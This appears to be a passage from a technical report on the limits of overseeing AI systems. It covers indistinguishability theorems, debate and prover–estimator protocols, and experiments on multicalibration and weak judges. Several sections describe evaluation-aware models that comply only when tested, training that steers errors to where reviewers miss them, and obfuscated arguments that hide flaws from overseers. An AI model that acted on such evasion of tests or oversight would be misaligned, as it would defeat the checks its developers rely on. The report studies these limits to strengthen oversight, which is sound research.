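A better proof would not improve the guarantee for the smaller slice, because a system that fails on every case in a 0.1% slice changes the average of any test by at most 0.001. To bring $\varepsilon/\delta$ down to 0.1 for that slice, the overseer needs $\varepsilon=0.0001$. This takes about 30,000 clean samples, even if the flaw is obvious whenever it appears.

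Another limitation, easy to miss because of the word "model", is that the theorem compares the slice with *some* equally dense part of the expert's outputs, not with what the expert would have produced on the same cases. If the slice covers medical questions, its dense model might include the expert's answers to quite different questions.

Both problems shrink when the overseer can pick out the slice. Suppose the class contains a test $s$ that marks the slice, and the product $fs$ for each test $f$. The totals of $fs$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between system and expert, and so do the sizes of the slices, so the average of $f$ within the slice differs by at most $2\varepsilon/\delta$. This comparison is with the expert's outputs on the marked cases. A separate sample from the slice, such as a set of medical questions, is better still because it avoids dividing by $\delta$. The guarantee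 is still weakened in full for slices that nobody has thought of or can describe.

Whether an average-case guarantee is enough depends on how much harm a single failure can do. *Low stakes alignment* argues that it is enough when little is at stake in each decision, because developers can keep collecting data from actual use and retraining the system before anything irreversible happens. This condition is demanding, since it requires that AI systems be unable to quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources. If one failure in a thousand cases could do either, average performance within 0.001 of the ideal would provide little assurance.

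### Systems that react

All of these are theorems once someone has fixed the distributions and the class of tests. With an AI system, fixing them is the difficult part, and that step relies on analogy.

The theorems assume that a case does not change because someone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops this assumption. A system is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on some signal that carries information about the test. The signal need not identify the test with certainty, and the dependence need not be strategic. For example, a model that has overfitted to the style of benchmark questions is evaluation-aware. Two systems with different aims can then behave identically in every test and differently afterwards. In this report's terms, they are 0-indistinguishable on the test distribution, so more test results cannot separate them. As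 an existence proof, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply perfectly under explicit signs of evaluation. Compliance identified the policy less well when the prompts only implied the same intent.

An overseer can recover part of the original setting by reviewing a random sample of outputs the system has already produced in ordinary use. Choosing the sample afterwards can't have influenced those outputs, so the sample average is an unbiased estimate for the period it covers. The estimate doesn't extend to the next period if the system or its circumstances change.

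Training against the overseer's verdicts is a more serious breach. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The hard-core lemma suggests how bad this could get. In the example above, a panel might be right on 98% of ordinary cases, yet a shift in the distribution that makes some cases up to 50 times as likely can reduce every individual overseer to 55% accuracy. The lemma proves only that such a shift exists. The claim that training finds it is a conjecture, though a reasonable one when the system is stronger than its overseer and is rewarded for the overseer's approval.

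### Circuits, people and models

Impossibility results for circuits extend easily to people. If no circuit of size $s$ can distinguish two worlds, and a circuit of that size could imitate a person's whole procedure, including notes and tools, then the person cannot distinguish them either. A trained neural network reading a text of limited length is itself a large circuit, so the results apply directly to model overseers.

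Applying the hard-core lemma to all circuits of some size requires assuming that every circuit up to some larger size errs on at least a $\delta$ fraction of cases, including circuits that nobody could find. Proving this for a particular oversight task would require a lower bound on circuit size for that task. In practice, the evidence shows only that the overseers people have tried make mistakes, which is a much weaker claim. One can instead apply the lemma to a list of actual overseers and their votes, and check the assumption on cases with known answers, but the conclusion then covers only the overseers on the list.

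Using a bigger overseer does not necessarily solve the problem, because supersimulators can fool overseers far larger than themselves. However, the theorem's bound on the size of supersimulators is too loose to support conclusions about any particular model.

### Existence, likelihood and the second world

Indistinguishability limits how well an overseer can tell a sound system from a flawed one, but it does not determine how likely a flaw is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system is flawed, and the overseer accepts sound systems 99% of the time and flawed ones 98% of the time. After an acceptance, the chance of a flaw is still 0.99%. The acceptance is almost no evidence of soundness, but the system is still probably sound, for whatever reasons made the initial 1% credible. People can deliberately build pairs of models, one flawed and one sound, that no efficient test can tell apart.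 This shows that such pairs exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

In cryptography, the problem specifies the two distributions to be distinguished. An overseer has to specify the alternative to the system it hopes it has, and that choice largely determines whether tests can distinguish the two. If the alternative is a system that writes code with more bugs, tests can measure the difference in average behavior. But no test can detect an alternative that is defined to behave identically in every test and badly on some other input, so in that case the limit on the overseer follows directly from the definition.

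One can object that this argument proves too much, since no finite set of observations excludes every rival explanation, yet engineers still certify bridges. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can find failures and bound how often they occur under the tested conditions, but holds that they cannot identify a system's underlying aims from compliance alone. Similarly, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) holds that finite observations cannot in general certify alignment over an open-ended range of inputs, but allows that particular properties of restricted systems may be checkable.

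Engineers inspecting a bridge can rule out most rival explanations with a theory of materials, and steel does not behave differently when an inspector is present. Overseers of AI systems need another way to rule out rival explanations. Santos-Grueiro concludes that input–output behaviour alone cannot generally do this, and that verification would also need structural or internal evidence.

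## Interaction, deeper access and experiments

The limits on certification apply to an overseer that runs its own tests on the cases it receives. An overseer may be able to do more by examining the system's predictions or code, asking follow-up questions, or setting two systems against each other. Experimenters have measured how predictors and judges perform in practice.

### Four levels of access

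Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, analysed how much an auditor gains from access. In their example, a medical board audits a program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving five years. The board receives a patient's file with an outcome attached, which is either what happened or a random draw from the program's prediction. The program passes if no test available to the board accepts the two kinds of record at rates that differ by more than $\varepsilon$.

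In the table, $s$ is the size of the board's test, $q$ is the number of questions the board asks, and $n$ is the number of bits in a file. The last column gives a size at which some program always passes.

| Access | What the board sees | Size of a passing program |
|---|---|---|
| None | The file and an outcome | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Sample | Also the prediction for that patient | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
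| Query | Also predictions for any other patients the board asks about | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code | The program's full description | $n^{2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

Passing a board that has no access is essentially multiaccuracy, with groups of patients as the tests. A board that also sees the prediction can restrict each group to patients with the same prediction, and the condition then becomes multicalibration.

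A passing program exists at every level, however complicated the real causes of survival are, but like any simulator it may be wrong about every patient. Suppose half the patients will survive and no feasible computation on the files can identify them. Then a program that always predicts ½ passes, and reading its one line of code doesn't help the board.

The regularity loop builds all of these programs by adding one successful test at a time, and for $\varepsilon=0.1$ it stops within 24 corrections. A test that uses only the prediction for the patient at hand can reuse a value the program has already computed, so the final program contains at most 24 tests. A test that also uses the predictions for nine other patients needs nine more copies of the current program, so each correction makes the program about ten times larger. After 24 corrections it could contain about $10^{23}$ tests.

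Dwork and colleagues show that much smaller programs cannot always pass, assuming that counting cliques is as hard as it appears. A clique is a set of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. Suppose the cases are graphs, and the outcome depends on the number of triangles in some cases, 4-cliques in others, 5-cliques in others, and so on. A board that cannot count 5-cliques can still check an outcome that depends on them. For each vertex, it asks the program how many 4-cliques there are among the vertex's neighbours. The answers count every 5-clique five times, so the board adds them up and divides by five. It checks the 4-clique answers against the triangle answers in the same way, and it can count triangles itself. (In the actual proof, each outcome is one bit derived from a count, and the board asks each question in several randomised forms because the program may be wrong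 on a few inputs.)

A program that passes must therefore count large cliques, even though every test is fast. Its running time is a power of the graph's size whose exponent grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. If the tests have no access or only sample access, the size of a passing program is always polynomial in $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

The board's extra power comes from asking about cases related to the one under review. Dwork and colleagues prove that a board modeled as a circuit gains nothing over sample access if it must ask all its questions before it sees the case and keeps only a short summary of the answers. They conclude that auditors of risk scores used in courts should at least be able to query the program. Their proof that queries can expose much more uses outcomes designed for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often queries would do so with a real program.

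### Questioning a stronger system

In the clique example, the board checks answers it could not have computed. In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier does the same by questioning a strong prover, and it accepts a false claim only with a small, known probability.

Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial in 100 variables adds up to $V$ over all $2^{100}$ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The verifier has time to evaluate the polynomial at one point, but not at $2^{100}$. They proceed as follows:

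1. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, which should be the sum over the other 99.
2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to $V$.
3. The verifier picks a random number for the first variable. The value of the prover's polynomial there becomes the new claim, about a sum over 99 variables.

After 100 rounds every variable has a value, and the verifier evaluates the original polynomial once.

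If the claim is false, the prover can pass the check only by sending a wrong polynomial. If no variable appears with a power above 3, the wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at no more than three points, so the next claim is also false unless the verifier happens to pick one of them. With arithmetic modulo a prime near $2^{61}$, the chance that the verifier picks such a point in at least one of the 100 rounds is at most $300/2^{61}$, or about $10^{-16}$.

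Adi Shamir used this technique to prove that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. This is compatible with the limits on certification because the prover's replies give the overseer evidence it could not have produced alone. The verifier's random choices make it hard for a prover to keep false replies consistent.

Questions about human judgement don't come with a polynomial to evaluate, and most work on overseeing AI has given the prover an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead develops efficient single-prover protocols for computations that consult an outside oracle, which is how theorists usually represent human judgement.

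### Debate and arguments with hidden flaws

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue over a claim, repeatedly breaking it into smaller ones, until a person can judge the piece still in dispute. The original analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their protocols, an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. For instance, a person might judge a few sentences of a contract, whatever its length. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument that people could check.

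Breaking claims down step by step avoids this problem but allows *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both sides can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so both know that one of these claims is false. But finding the false one means factoring the number, which neither can do. If the opponent must pick one of $q$ claims at random in each of $d$ rounds, the chance of reaching the flaw is $1/q^d$.

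### Prover–estimator debate

In the later protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover's opponent, called the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw. The game between them is zero-sum.

1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw from that probability produces a yes or no, and the prover earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if it matches the prover's answer. Here $\rho$ is a number that describes how robust the argument is.
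2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and a fixed rule works out whether the larger claim would then be true (1) or false (0).
4. If the prover said "too low", it earns this 1 or 0 minus the estimator's earlier probability, times a scale factor. If it said "too high", it earns the negative of that amount.
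5. The prover picks a subclaim to pursue, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with rewards $\rho$ times larger.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw. The prover must supply the evidence for this judgement without seeing the rest of the debate.

In the factoring example, the estimator can give each range a $1/q$ chance of containing the smaller factor. The prover has no better estimate, so it cannot profit by pointing to an error.

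An honest prover needs an argument that is *ρ-stable*. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $e$, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most $\rho e$, however the errors are correlated. Suppose a claim rests on the majority of five pieces of evidence, four of which are sound. If a random two of the four turn out to be wrong, each is wrong half the time and the conclusion always fails, so $\rho=2$. For a chain of five necessary steps, $\rho=5$, because each step could fail in a different fifth of cases. (An earlier version defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem incorrect. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error.)

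Stability prevents the estimator from hiding a false probability among many small errors. Suppose $\rho=2$ and $d=3$, so an honest prover earns 1/16 from an honest estimator. By misstating its first probability by $e$, the estimator can gain $e/16$. If it then assesses the subclaims truthfully, the prover points out the discrepancy and earns $e/8$. To hide the discrepancy completely, the estimator must misstate some subclaim's probability by at least $e/2$. Rewards double in the next round, so the prover again earns $e/8$ for exposing that error. This continues until human judgement settles, at full reward, a claim whose probability is still off by at least $e/8$. Lying therefore leaves the estimator at least $e/16$ worse off overall.

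An honest prover that can answer every subclaim in a stable argument therefore earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. For a dishonest prover, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator keeps its average earnings to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta .$$

Wrong answers thus reduce the prover's reward. Suppose $\eta$ is 1% of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, the assumptions about the argument fail on similarly few questions, and both systems are close enough to their best strategies. Then the prover is right on more than 95% of questions.

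Computational indistinguishability bounds what dishonest provers can earn. The estimator's probabilities are a simulator for the true answers to the subclaims. The prover's choices of which subclaim to pursue and which direction of error to allege act as tests with sample access, meaning they can see the probabilities. If no such test has an advantage above $\delta$, replacing the randomly drawn answers with the true ones changes the prover's expected earnings in a round by at most $\delta$. The prover is also paid for spotting errors in the previous round's probability, which is worth at most another $\delta$. Each round therefore gives the prover at most $2\delta$, and a small enough $\delta$ keeps the total below $\eta$.

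The estimator's size is of order $q2^{3q}nd^2/\eta^2$, where $n$ is the length of the question and each gate may consult the prover. For $q=5$, $\rho=2$, $d=3$ and $\eta$ equal to 1% of 1/16, this is about four trillion times $n$, ignoring constant factors. This size is polynomial in $n$ when the other quantities are fixed, but far from practical. The proof builds the estimator from a known prover strategy, so the prover must commit first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover during training.

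An honest prover can still lose if every argument it can find is unstable, as a long mathematical proof may be. For such claims, the paper suggests machine-checked proofs. It also suggests using the prover's average earnings to judge whether training has worked. This is reliable only if the estimator plays close to its best reply, because a dishonest prover can earn just as much against a poor estimator.

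### Testing trained predictors

An experiment can try only some of the tests that a theorem covers. If one succeeds on fresh data, the predictor is distinguishable from the truth by every class that contains that test. If all fail, the result applies only to the tests tried. More data would not solve this. About half a billion labelled cases would be enough to estimate the averages of all circuits with 100,000 gates on 40-bit inputs to within five percentage points, but nobody could run all those circuits.

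Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether ordinary training already produces multicalibrated predictors. They used five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 groups, such as older borrowers or comments that mention a religion. In more than 45,000 runs, they applied two algorithms that repair multicalibration, and they compared these with isotonic regression, which adjusts the overall scores and ignores groups. The table shows the calibration error in the worst group, using the better of the two repair algorithms.

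| Data and model | Before | Multicalibration repair | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending (MEPS), neural network | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Medical spending (MEPS), naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

The small change for the neural network on medical spending is within the noise. On the tabular datasets, models that were well calibrated overall usually had little error in any group, and repair added little. Repair helped more on text and images. For a vision model trained on tissue slides, it reduced the worst-group error from 0.07 to 0.02. Repair can also lower accuracy, because the algorithms need data that could otherwise have gone into training. On the product reviews, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through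 Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also reports that some models already had low error before repair, but that repair usually reduced it further.

These results show that training can satisfy a short list of natural tests without extra work, but they provide little evidence about larger classes of tests. Hansen and colleagues point out that almost any imperfect predictor fails on some group, namely the cases it gets wrong. Recognising that group may require at least as much computation as the predictor itself.

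*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) searches for groups automatically. Users name the features that matter, and decision trees look for combinations of features and predicted values where the predictions are off. The algorithm corrects those predictions and searches again, much like the regularity loop, until the corrections stop helping on held-out data. In live comparisons at Meta, MCGrad did significantly better than a standard recalibration method on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 other models, it reduced calibration error in 86% and log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, in 89%.

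Tax and colleagues also separate the size of an error from the evidence for it. They score the evidence by dividing the error by the random variation expected of a calibrated predictor. On a single group, a calibrated predictor scores about 1.6 on average. An error of 0.05 is strong evidence of miscalibration if its score is 20, but could easily be chance if its score is 2. When the search stops, it has found no further correction that helps on the available data, but a different kind of test might still find one.

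### A test that the topics missed

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found such a test. They predicted whether answers from the language model Qwen3-8B were correct and multicalibrated the predictions by topic. On held-out questions about computer security, answers with 70–80% confidence looked well calibrated, with average confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%.

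They then split these answers by the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning considered several plausible answers and 90.6% otherwise. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups, so overconfidence in the first group had cancelled underconfidence in the second within the topic. The predictor had passed the topic tests but failed once the tests could use the reasoning, which provided a distinguisher.

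Adding groups based on the reasoning reduced the mean squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with multicalibration by topic alone. The method requires only that some features of the written reasoning correlate with errors, not that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues keep the scores out of training, so training doesn't reward the model for changing its reasoning to improve them.

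Dwork and colleagues anticipated this situation. Richer descriptions of the cases can reveal errors in a predictor that passed every earlier test, and the loop can then resume. The energy argument still limits how many times this can happen.

### Weaker judges and stronger models

Experiments on debate measure whether interaction helps a particular judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with a single AI adviser on claims about Covid and the climate. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. Both gained more from a correct adviser than from a debate, but their accuracy fell sharply when the adviser was confidently wrong. Debate was more robust, especially for the weaker judge.

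*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known correct answers. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, and a second copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer. The table shows how much the critic improved macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

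| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference. A simpler judge prompt halved the gain from critique in the first pair, to 7.3 points, because the judge then did better without a critic. Replacing the judge with the larger Qwen model reduced the gain to 3.3 points for the same reason.

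Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's points. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic took part. For gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

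In the successful pairs, the judge and critic together could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, so right and wrong solutions were not indistinguishable to the judge and critic together. The pairs without a gain show only that those critics did not help those judges. The experiment doesn't test the prover–estimator theorem, because it had no recursive subclaims or probability estimates, and its debaters had not been trained to win.
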